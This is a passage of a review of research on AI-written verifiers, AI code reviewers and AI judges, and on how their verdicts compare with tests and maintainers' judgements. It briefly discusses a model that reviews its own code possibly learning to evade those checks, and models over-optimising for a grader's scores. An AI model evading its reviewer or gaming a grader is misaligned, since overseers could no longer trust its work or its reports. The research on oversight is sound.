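Most models did much worse. On average across all 19 models, verifiers accepted 40.2% of correct patches and rejected 90.6% of wrong ones. GPT-5.1's verifiers accepted no correct patches, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −25.9, well below the score for rejecting everything.

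Resistance to attacks was a poor sign of quality, because a verifier that rejects nearly everything also rejects attacks. For 17 of the 19 models, the code verifiers accepted 0.0% of the attacks, and those 17 include the models with the best and worst scores.

There are reasons to be careful with the good results too. The 47 tasks have only 190 correct patches in total, and some of these are superficial variations on a single repair. In the Django task, all four correct cases are the reference solution or variants of it. A verifier could do well on such cases and still reject a correct repair that takes a different approach. The issues and their fixes are also public, so a model may have seen them in training. Finally, the verdicts treated as correct come from the original benchmark's tests. The researchers audited them, but the score still measures agreement with another set of tests rather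 than with an expert who has read the patch.

### Finding a bug and ranking solutions

Two experiments from 2025 tested parts of verifier writing in isolation. The models used are old, so the numbers do not describe current systems, but the differences between results are still informative.

*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) draws on 500 Codeforces problems and 100,000 incorrect programs that people had submitted for them. In one exercise, a model received a problem and one faulty program and had to find an input on which the program failed. The best model, Qwen3-32B, succeeded 43.8% of the time, while two experienced human competitors averaged 93.3% on a sample of 20 problems. Qwen did much worse on programs that were too slow (21.2%) than on those that gave wrong answers (52.2%).

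In the other exercise, models were given only the problem and wrote a set of test inputs. One input from Qwen3-32B caught 50.8% of the incorrect programs, but 20 inputs together caught 95.7%, close to the human competitors' 97.2%. Broad testing can therefore make up for a poor understanding of any one bug. But a verifier must also accept correct programs, which this benchmark, TestCase-Eval, doesn't test. Yang and colleagues also left out every problem that has more than one valid output for the same input.

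Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring Verifiers*, had models write ten tests for each of a set of short Python exercises, then used the tests to rank candidate solutions of varying quality. The top model, OpenAI's o3-mini, wrote tests that ranked the best solution first 88.2% of the time on one set of exercises and 79.9% on another. Writing more tests improved the rankings up to a point. DeepSeek-R1 reached 91.6% on the first set but levelled off on the second, and two weaker models began to level off at about 20 tests.

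Model-written tests may be good enough for choosing among several attempts but too unreliable for deciding whether any of them is acceptable. If one of the ten tests has the wrong expected answer, a correct solution can still rank first with nine passes. Under the SWE-bench rule, which requires a program to pass every test, the same faulty test would cause every correct solution to fail.

### Do better instructions help?

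If models write poor verifiers because they misunderstand the job, it should help to explain the job to them. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tested this in November 2026. They took an existing open-source harness, OpenCode, and added three things to it:

- The *evidence header* lists exactly what the verifier will be able to see when it runs, such as the final files or a record of the agent's messages. Every check must rest on that evidence. If a change in the environment can settle a question, it overrides anything the agent claimed to have done. If nothing on the list can settle a requirement, the verifier must leave it unchecked.
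- The *rule library* contains 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and airline operations. It supplies requirements that a task description may leave out, and the model looks up only those that apply. The library is available only when the verifier can see what the agent did and said along the way.
- The *authoring principles* are nine general rules. Among other things, they tell the model to judge results rather than implementation details, to use the loosest comparison that still separates right from wrong, and to make sure that the finished verifier loads.

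The researchers measured agreement with the benchmarks' official verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *e* = *vt* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *t*)

Here *o* is the share of attempts on which the two verdicts match, *v* is the share that the new verifier passes, *t* is the share that the official one passes, and *e* is the agreement expected by chance. If a third of the attempts are correct, a verifier that rejects everything agrees with the official verdict two-thirds of the time, but *e* is also two-thirds, so κ is 0. As in VerifierBench, a missing verdict counts as an error.

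With the model GLM-5.2, Veritas scored 0.720 on 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. If a third of all attempts were correct and its verifiers passed a third of all attempts, that score would mean the verifiers judged about 88% of attempts correctly. OpenCode without Veritas's additions scored 0.678, and the best of the seven unmodified harnesses scored 0.693. Veritas's lead is too small to be convincing, since another run of it on the same tasks scored 0.741 and the researchers had used these tasks while designing the system. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Veritas scored 0.692, slightly below Codex's 0.720.

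The SWE-bench test was also easy. The attempts were the reference patch, an empty patch, and the reference patch with one of its added lines missing. None was a correct patch written differently, so the 0.720 result is weak evidence about the kind of false rejection that dominates in VerifierBench.

When the researchers removed the evidence header, the SWE-bench figure fell from 0.741 to 0.579, mainly because 46 attempts received no verdict, up from 15. Agreement on the rest hardly changed. The rule library plays no part in SWE-bench, where the verifier sees only the patched code. On these coding tasks, the additions seem to have helped mostly by getting the model to produce a verifier that runs.

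They made more difference on a customer-service benchmark, where κ rose from 0.563 to 0.787. Giving the model the extra task knowledge in the header and the rule library, without the authoring principles that explain how to use it, lowered κ to 0.250 because the model wrote more checks and rejected more correct work.

The clearest evidence of remaining weakness comes from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that the researchers added only after they had finalized the design. Veritas scored 0.465, ahead of all seven unmodified harnesses, but its verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, while rejecting 89% of the incomplete or corrupted ones. This agrees with VerifierBench, although the findings are not fully independent because three researchers worked on both papers. Zhang and colleagues found that the benchmarks' official verifiers more often make the opposite error,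 accepting wrong work.

### What to do when the model doesn't know the answer

Two of the Veritas cases show how a verifier can handle a task whose answer its author doesn't know. In one, a program had to locate damage on a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. The placeholder supplied with the task always returned the centre of the plate. OpenCode's verifier gave the program signals from an undamaged plate and checked only that it returned a point on the plate, so the placeholder passed. The Veritas verifier altered the signals to imitate damage at three known points and required the program to find them to within 3 cm. It rejected the placeholder and accepted the reference solution. This is like constructing a problem backwards from its solution, so the model writing the verifier didn't need to know how to locate damage itself.

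In the other, less encouraging case, a program had to predict which positions in six protein sequences share an unnamed feature. Verifiers from two other harnesses worked out or guessed a wrong answer and rejected the reference solution. The Veritas verifiers checked little more than the answer's format and whether every listed position held the amino acid cysteine. They gave the right verdict on all seven attempts, but every wrong attempt had a missing or damaged answer file. A well-formed answer that picked the wrong cysteines would presumably have passed. Loosening a check that the model can't get right avoids false rejections but risks false acceptances, and these test cases measured only the benefit.

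General instructions have had a similar effect on the related job of writing evaluations of AI agents from their code and records of their behaviour. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes EvalAgent, a system that gives a coding assistant detailed guidance on evaluation. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, 65% of EvalAgent's evaluations ran and produced meaningful results at the first attempt, compared with 17.5% for a single prompt and 30% for an assistant that planned before writing the code. But an assistant that looked only at the agent's source code reached 60%, partly because some of its evaluations ran on stand-ins for the agent's real behaviour.

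An evaluation can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing. One of the unguided assistants scored travel itineraries by searching for action verbs, so "the museum was closed" earned as much credit as a detailed plan for a visit. In 79.5% of comparisons, experts preferred EvalAgent's evaluations to those of the assistant that planned first, but the study did not establish how often EvalAgent's verdicts were correct.

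### How much of the accepted work is correct?

People who rely on a verifier mostly want to know the probability that work it passed is correct. That probability depends on both the verifier's error rates and how often the coding system succeeds.

Let *p* be the share of attempts that are correct, *r* the share of correct attempts that the verifier rejects, and *a* the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. The correct attempts that pass make up *p*(1 − *r*) of the total, and the wrong attempts that pass make up (1 − *p*)*a*. The share of accepted work that is correct is therefore:

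*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

GPT-6 Astra's verifiers accepted 67.4% of correct work and rejected 94.6% of wrong work, so *r* is 32.6% and *a* is 5.4%. Suppose a coding system makes 1,000 attempts at hard tasks and gets 100 of them right. The verifier passes about 67 of the 100 correct attempts and about 49 of the 900 wrong ones, so only 58% of the work that passes is correct. The table gives this percentage for other success rates, and for Astra's rates on code tasks alone.

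| Share of attempts that are correct | Share of accepted work that is correct, all task types | Share of accepted work that is correct, code tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 97% |
| 10% | 58% | 78% |
| 1% | 11% | 24% |

These figures are only illustrative. The rates in the middle column are averages over very different types of task. Both sets of rates come from cases that researchers constructed, and the mistakes coding systems make in practice may be easier or harder to catch. The calculation also assumes that error rates stay the same as tasks get harder, which may be optimistic.

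The example shows that false acceptances matter more than false rejections on hard tasks, even though Astra's verifiers make false rejections about six times as often. With a success rate of 10%, eliminating every false rejection would raise the share of accepted work that is correct from 58% to only 67%, while halving the false acceptances would raise it to about 74%. Reaching 90% with the same rate of false rejections would require the verifier to accept no more than about 0.8% of wrong attempts. The verifiers that reject everything don't affect this share, but they do waste correct work.

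A verifier's pass needs more checking on a task the system usually fails than on routine work, especially if the system retried until something passed.

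## Can AI reviewers judge what tests cannot?

A verifier can judge only what someone has written a check for. A model judge is an AI model that grades or criticises work by reading it, so it can also assess whether code is clear, whether the design suits the job, and whether the program follows instructions that don't affect its output.

*ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used both tests and review to score coding agents on building 20 software projects, mostly in C++. Tests made up 80% of each score, and a review by simple scripts and a language model made up the other 20%. The review caught agents that had used forbidden libraries, left out required files, or written the code but never uploaded it to the shared repository. Doing well on tests does not guarantee doing well on review. In the Augment harness, GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on tests (72.1 to 66.1) but scored much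 lower on review (73.3 to 86.3).

An AI judge may miss a bug, invent one, or give credit for code that merely looks good. Irrelevant information can also sway it, so Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) did not tell the AI judge in *DevBench*, a benchmark of code-completion tasks, which model had written each piece of code. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash partly because an audit had found that cues about a work's source or age changed its verdicts less often than GPT-4o's.

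### Training a critic on planted bugs

CriticGPT, OpenAI's bug-finding critic from 2024, was based on GPT-4. Training a critic requires people to rate its critiques, and they can't do this well if they don't know what is wrong with the code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* describes the team's solution, which was to plant the bugs:

1. A contractor takes code that ChatGPT wrote and inserts a subtle bug.
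2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had found it in a code review, and checks that an existing AI critic misses it at least once in three attempts.
3. The contractor rates four critiques of the altered code. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth is the contractor's own description of the bug.
4. A second model learns to predict these ratings, and training strengthens the kinds of critique that it rates highly.

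Raters agreed with each other more often when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

One of the paper's examples is a function that should open only files inside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with `/safedir`. CriticGPT flagged that files in a folder with a similar name, such as `/safedir2`, would also pass this check. A test would have caught this only if its author had thought of that case.

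Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in more than 80% of cases with planted bugs, a larger share than with naturally occurring bugs. CriticGPT also caught many more of the planted bugs than people did, which is better evidence because preferences partly reflect writing style. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. The researchers thought the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular libraries. They also thought some people could surely beat the models. The contractors who planted the bugs had looked for ones that a critic sometimes missed, which put the models at a disadvantage, but CriticGPT had the advantage of having trained on bugs of the same kind.

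CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did. The more problems a critique lists, the more likely it is to include both the real bug and a false one. To control this trade-off, the researchers had the model write 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and picked the one with the highest score on this formula:

score = predicted human rating + *k* × number of passages criticised

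A larger *k* favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false claims. The researchers did not know which value was best for training.

Contractors working with CriticGPT started from its critique and could delete, edit or add comments. These teams wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone, and invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone. The teams were no more thorough than CriticGPT, and contractors deleted comments more often than they added them, so people seem to have contributed mostly by removing false claims, which requires being able to recognise them.

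### A reviewer for everyday use

CriticGPT read short pieces of code, with no access to the rest of a project. Later AI reviewers typically received only the diff, the lines that a change adds and removes. A diff doesn't show whether the change will break something elsewhere. The reviewer that Trębacz describes, trained as part of OpenAI's coding models GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, can search the whole repository and run code. With the same access, the general-purpose GPT-5 found more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms than it did with the diff alone. Training specifically for code review improved the results further.

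Every comment takes up a developer's time, even if it turns out to be wrong. Trębacz gives a formula for how much a comment is worth:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose an AI reviewer comments on a possible bug that would take 60 minutes to deal with later. Checking the comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. If *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, it saves an expected 60*p* − 10 − 20(1 − *p*) minutes, or 80*p* − 30, so it is worth making if *p* is above 37.5%. If the code is harder to follow and checking takes 40 minutes, the threshold rises to 75%. A reviewer therefore has to be right more often when its claims are harder to check, unless the bugs it finds would also take longer to deal with later. A comment about a typo may not be worth making even if it is certainly correct, because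 it may save less time than it takes to read.

OpenAI chose to favour precision, the share of comments that are correct, over recall, the share of real problems that the reviewer finds. Trębacz argues that developers will stop using a tool that is slow or raises too many false alarms, and then it protects nobody. But the formula doesn't favour precision in every case. With the original figures for checking and false alarms, a 5% chance of a bug that would waste 10,000 minutes is well worth raising, even though 19 out of 20 such comments would be wrong. Developers can adjust the balance by giving the reviewer written instructions.

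As of December 2025, the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. The last two figures are a rough guide to precision, because an author may follow a bad suggestion or ignore a good one. They don't measure recall, because the 64% of Codex pull requests that received no comment may have been fine or may have had bugs that the reviewer missed.

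Codex and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so they may miss the same bugs. The OpenAI team watches for signs that the model is learning to avoid its own checks. Trębacz acknowledges that there is no clean way to measure this, so the team compares how often the reviewer finds problems that authors act on in code written by Codex and by people. She considers the results similar enough to suggest that oversight isn't meaningfully weakening. This evidence is weak, because a bug that the reviewer consistently misses produces no comment and so can't lower the 46%.

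### Grading for training and reviewing for people

Trębacz argues that using one model both to grade code during training and to review it for developers risks failure at both jobs. During training, no developer has to read the complaints, so the grader can try to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises more false alarms. It can also have extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to guess what the developer wanted. A model that reviews code for developers has to work with incomplete requests and changing conventions, and each false alarm makes developers more likely to ignore its next comment.

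False alarms that follow a pattern can be harmful during training, because the model learns from them. Trębacz warns that a model over-optimised for its grader's scores may write overly cautious or stylised code, which would frustrate its users.

### Does reviewing cost less than writing?

To show that a code change is wrong, a reviewer may need only to make one good guess about where it fails and check that guess. To measure how much computation this saves, the OpenAI team had GPT-5.1-Codex review changes with known problems under different limits on tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The reviewer found a large share of the serious problems even with a small fraction of the tokens that a model uses to write code. Raising the limit mostly reduced false alarms.

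As the budget shrank, however, recall fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. The savings are therefore less certain for model-written code, whose volume created the need for automated review. Trębacz suggests that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to check.

The test set also contained only problems that an earlier AI reviewer had raised and people had confirmed, so it can't measure how often a cheap review misses problems that neither of them noticed. If the new reviewer reports a problem that isn't in the test set, someone still has to check whether it is real.

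### How closely do AI judges agree with experts?

The simplest case is a yes-or-no question about an explicit rule. Lu and colleagues had several annotators decide whether submissions broke the rules of a task, and took the majority view. The AI judge gave the same answer 85.2% of the time, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.710. These figures imply about 49% agreement by chance, so roughly half of the cases must have been violations. Violations may be much rarer in ordinary use. If only 10% of submissions broke a rule and the judge had the same 14.8% error rate on violations and non-violations, only about 39% of the violations it reported would be real.

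Overall quality is harder to define. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) uses 129 tasks built from records of people using coding agents, and scores the results from 0 to 2 on eleven qualities, such as whether the code runs, how readable it is and how much repair it would need. One AI agent reads the code, another runs the program and takes screenshots, and a judge model, GLM-5.3-Flash, assigns the scores. The researchers run the whole process three times and average the scores.

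Shi and colleagues calibrated the AI judge against human scores. Two annotators with software development experience first scored 56 pieces of work independently and explained their scores. The researchers clarified the scoring guide wherever the explanations revealed an ambiguity, and repeated the process until agreement was high. A third annotator then reviewed the work and both sets of scores and decided the final scores. Given the same guide, the AI judge did not match these final scores closely enough, so the researchers rewrote its instructions over several rounds, adding details about what evidence to look for and how serious a fault had to be.

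The calibrated judge agreed with the final scores 93.0% of the time on whether a quality deserved more than zero, while the two original annotators averaged 92.9%. Agreement on the exact score varied widely between qualities, and the judge did worse on several that depended on running the program or looking at the screen.

The 93.0% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Shi and colleagues appear to have measured it on the same 56 pieces of work they used to adjust the judge's instructions, so agreement on new work could be lower. The distinction between zero and more than zero is also coarse. If 93% of the final scores were above zero, a judge that never gave a zero would match that figure.

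Still, the judge can find faults that tests of individual components would miss. In one task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the server side of a workflow-management tool but left a placeholder where the pages should have been. The judge pointed this out, and the model added working pages, forms and menus. Across all the models, revising in response to feedback raised scores by an average of 10 percentage points, more than a second attempt without feedback did. Because the same judge scored the revisions, the increase partly reflects how well the models could satisfy that judge. With Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, scores rose on 71 tasks but fell on 34.

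### When the judge cannot run the code

Kumarappan and colleagues gave their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more limited job. It could read but not run code completions, which are passages a coding assistant suggests as a developer types, and it rated them from 0 to 10 for relevance and helpfulness. The researchers refined its instructions using records of 10,000 completions that developers had accepted, edited or rejected. They then had three annotators independently score 450 others.

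The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the annotators' average (a value of 1 would mean that both put the completions in exactly the same order). The correlation ranged from 0.74 for the language C# to 0.87 for Python. In 50 cases, or 11%, the judge and the annotators differed by more than two points. The judge's score was too high in 31 of these:

- In 19 cases, the code looked plausible but contained a subtle logical error, such as a loop that stopped one item too early.
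- In 12 cases, the code included extra features or checks that the task didn't call for. The judge rewarded them as helpful, and the annotators marked them down.

In the other 19, the judge's score was too low. Thirteen of these involved brief but accurate documentation, and six involved correct code written in an unconventional way.

A correlation of 0.81 might suggest that the judge could stand in for tests, but its ranking of the models was very different from the one based on test results:

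| Model | Attempts that passed the tests (%) | Judge's score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5 | 6.11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3 | 7.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.5 | 6.07 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.8 | 9.13 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 32.1 | 9.22 |

Kumarappan and colleagues say this is expected, because code can be relevant and helpful without passing every test. Some failures may also be false rejections, since AI models wrote the tests. But other results are hard to explain this way. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed the tests about 45% of the time in both C++ and JavaScript, yet the judge gave it 9.70 for C++ and 5.42 for JavaScript. Mistral Medium 3.5's C# completions passed none of the tests and had a similarity of 0.00 to the reference solutions, but the judge gave them 9.26. A similarity of exactly zero suggests that the completions were missing or unreadable when the researchers ran the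 tests. The judge may have seen the same faulty output or an intact version, but in either case a reader could not have detected the problem from its score.

### Work that people cannot grade

All these agreement figures come from work that people could grade, but AI judges would be most useful for work that people can't grade. High agreement where people can grade doesn't guarantee high agreement where they can't. Suppose a judge agrees with experts on 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones. Its overall agreement is 91.5% if 10% of the cases in a sample are hard, but only 74% if 60% are hard, even though the judge is the same. When the hard cases are too hard for the experts to grade, nobody can measure the judge's agreement rate on them.

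The judge's mistakes in DevBench give some reason to expect worse agreement on harder work. Its most common serious error was overrating code with a subtle logical fault, and such faults probably cause a larger share of failures when the task is difficult and the system is good at producing plausible code.

AI judges already grade systems that are probably more capable than they are. Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in 2025, graded GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both released in 2026. GLM-5.3-Flash graded Claude Fable 5. A weaker judge can partly compensate by running the program, since it takes little skill to notice that a page won't load. This helps less when the program runs but does something subtly wrong.

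*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence on whether a judge needs the right answer. It tested models from 2024 and 2025 on long solutions in which experts had marked the errors. On graduate-level science questions, the best model identified the first error in 69.1% of the flawed solutions. When OpenAI's o3 had the correct solution to compare with the flawed one, it identified the first error in 78.5%. For questions about applying theorems, the figures were 87.4% and 90.5%. A judge therefore seems to miss some errors because it lacks the right answer. But o3 was also told which solution was flawed, and that alone may have helped it. The percentages also include questions that the judge could have solved, so they may understate the problem for questions that it couldn't.

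A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. On short Python programs, the best model distinguished correct solutions from flawed ones about as well as human experts, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.981 to the experts' 0.984. Recchia and colleagues then collected arguments that gave the right verdict on a program but misdescribed its errors, and asked models and experts what was wrong with each argument. The best model's explanations matched the reference explanations 40.1% of the time, and the experts' did 26.4% of the time. Another AI model decided what counted as a match, and some mismatches may be different descriptions of the same flaw. Even so, measuring only agreement on verdicts would miss mistaken explanations, which may well lead a developer to fix the wrong thing even when the rejection is correct.

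A specific criticism has an advantage over a score because people may be able to confirm a problem that they would not have found themselves. The CriticGPT team showed this with answers from ChatGPT's training data, most of which did not involve code, that a human rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem with an answer, a person who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the answers. The comparison favours the critic because the 24% includes only answers that it had flagged. A convincing critique might also persuade someone that there is a problem when there isn't.

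When a reviewer reports no bugs, people have no claim to check, and Trębacz warns that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. One way to estimate how much a reviewer misses is to plant bugs in the code. This works even for bugs that most people would overlook, because whoever plants a bug knows where it is. But the CriticGPT team acknowledged that planted bugs are quite different from the mistakes that models make naturally. A reviewer could find nearly all the bugs that people think to plant and still miss the ones that a more capable system introduces.

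## How far does a passing score agree with an expert's judgement?

A project's maintainers decide which changes go into it, so asking them to judge patches that have passed the tests is a direct way to compare a passing score with an expert's judgement. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, did this with patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. It reported in March 2026 that the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of them, even after it corrected for noise in the maintainers' decisions.

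### How METR's study worked

Two of the four maintainers work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

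The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 of the benchmark's reference solutions, human patches that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch, although they may have recognised human patches already in their own code. They accepted each patch or asked for changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

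Some of the conditions favoured the agents. The researchers removed debugging files that the agents had left behind, and they asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. The maintainers saw several models' patches for the same issue in separate batches, but this didn't make them noticeably stricter or more lenient.

The main results assume that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. The 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, offer a limited check on this assumption. The maintainers found only one issue for which the tests had rejected a valid patch. The sample wasn't random, and SWE-bench has some faulty tests, but the results changed little when the researchers allowed for false rejections at this rate.

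### Correcting for noise in the reviews

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline:

corrected acceptance rate = raw acceptance rate / 0.68

If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its corrected acceptance rate is 50%. The test scores don't need this correction because all the human patches pass the tests. The table shows the average gap between the two standards and the approximate average scores that the gaps imply.

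| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 58% | 23% | 34.9 |
| Corrected | 58% | 33% | 24.2 |

The correction assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, a raw rate of 34% would mean only about 41% of the patches were good. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from a sample of 47 patches. Its margin of error is about 13 points, so the corrected value of a raw 34% could be anywhere between 42% and 62%. The study's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

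A gap remains even if one ignores the final details that reviewers tend to disagree about. In another analysis, the researchers counted a patch as successful if it passed the tests and a maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches reached the 80% mark, but the models' success rates were still about half their test scores.

METR also expressed the gap as a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgements. These estimates are rough because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified don't vary enough in length.

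### Why the maintainers rejected patches

Some rejected patches didn't fix the issue properly, and others fixed it but broke something else. In both cases, the tests accepted code that didn't work correctly. Other rejected patches worked, but their code was too verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

The mix of problems varied by model. The maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without working properly. They accepted only slightly more from Claude Opus 4, but many more of its patches fell short only in code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality.

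Relying on tests alone can distort a comparison between models. The tests barely distinguished GPT-5, which passed with 61 patches, from Claude Opus 4, which passed with 60, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which passed with 63. But the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models, so a comparison based only on the tests would favour GPT-5.

### Is the gap growing?

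Between 2024 and 2025, the models' test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than their corrected acceptance rates. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference isn't statistically significant at the 5% level. If the difference is real and persists, test scores will become a steadily worse guide to useful work.

The trend also depends heavily on GPT-5. When METR counted only models that led the field at release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, making it indistinguishable from no change. In scikit-learn, the gap appeared to narrow over time, though the data are noisy.

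The evidence that there is a gap is much stronger. The gap was still 20.6 points among the leading models, and it appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 43.1 in pytest.

### Objections to the comparison

The agents had one attempt at each patch and received no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models can't produce mergeable patches, and suggests that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. But the lack of feedback doesn't make the tests a better guide to whether a patch is ready.

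Feedback also takes reviewers' time, which automated evaluation is supposed to save. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code.

The maintainers also lacked the automated checks that their projects normally run on each change. They knew that the patches had passed tests, but they couldn't rerun the tests or check the formatting automatically. This could have affected the results in either direction, since the usual checks might have exposed more faults or reassured a maintainer who was unsure about a patch.

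Maintainers' standards may change as agents write and review more code. An earlier study, METR's *Research Update*, suggests that documentation and readable code may matter less if AI systems do most of the maintenance. The researchers thought this somewhat unlikely, because these qualities generally become more useful as a project grows.

Finally, the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models of 2026 may do better. Nobody appears to have repeated the study with them. Using the same benchmark would now be difficult because, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, it is increasingly contaminated. A model that has seen a project's own fix in training might reproduce it, and the maintainers' approval would then be weak evidence of the quality of the model's other work.

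There is indirect evidence of progress. METR (2026) reported that recent models seem to make developers faster, whereas those of early 2025 had slowed experienced developers down. But METR considers the trial behind the new finding unreliable, because some developers declined to take part or held back some of their work. A speedup also wouldn't show that test scores have moved closer to maintainers' decisions.

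### The nearest evidence on newer models

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark to measure whether maintainers would merge a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that more than 20 open-source developers created 150 tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. They also wrote the grading criteria. Some criteria are blockers, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. Any other patch earns a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

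In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. This implies that it scored roughly 87% on the easiest 50, so at least one recent model seems able to meet maintainers' written standards on easier tasks.

Maintainers wrote FrontierCode's criteria, but tests and AI models apply them. No maintainer sees the finished patch and decides whether to merge it, so FrontierCode doesn't replicate METR's study. Its headline scores also don't separate patches that didn't work from working patches that weren't good enough, so they can't be used to measure how much passing tests overstates quality.

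There are other reasons for caution. Cognition sells a coding agent and produced the evidence for the benchmark's accuracy itself. In its announcement, the company gives 81% both as the reduction in false acceptances compared with SWE-Bench Pro and as the reduction in all grading errors compared with other leading benchmarks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a revised version that gives zero to runs flagged for looking up solutions online, and Cognition has since moved to version 2.0.

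Records from live projects are more realistic but harder to interpret. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites data on 456,000 pull requests by coding agents, with acceptance rates from 35% to 64%, whereas headline scores on SWE-bench Verified were above 70%. But the tasks were different, and a developer may close a pull request for reasons unrelated to its quality or improve it before merging it.

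### Larger pieces of work

METR's maintainers reviewed small changes, for issues where the human patches changed an average of 17 lines. In METR's earlier study, published in August 2025, the average was more than 500. That study used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and each task had taken the projects' developers an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. The researchers then reviewed 15 of its patches themselves and found that none could be merged without further changes.

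The table shows the percentage of patches with each kind of problem.

| Problem | Failed the tests (11 patches) | Passed the tests (4 patches) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Inadequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Patches that passed the tests were much more likely to work, but they had most of the other problems about as often as patches that failed. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time it took to do the whole task by hand. They based this estimate on a comparison with the human patch and described it as very rough.

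Four passing patches are too few to establish a rate. If half of all such patches were mergeable, a sample of four would still contain no mergeable ones about 6% of the time. The difference between the two studies can't safely be attributed to task size, because the August study also used a single older model, required adequate tests and documentation, and had METR's own researchers review the patches.

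Szych and Schwerk (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, asked GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 to write, from scratch, a program that compares the DNA of different species, works out a family tree and groups similar species together. Each model made three attempts, using the same 14 prompts. The researchers repaired simple errors that stopped the programs from running, then applied seven tests to them. Finally, they asked developers to review one attempt by each model.

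| Model | Tests passed by the reviewed program | Developers who would choose to work with it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 7 | 6 of 10 |

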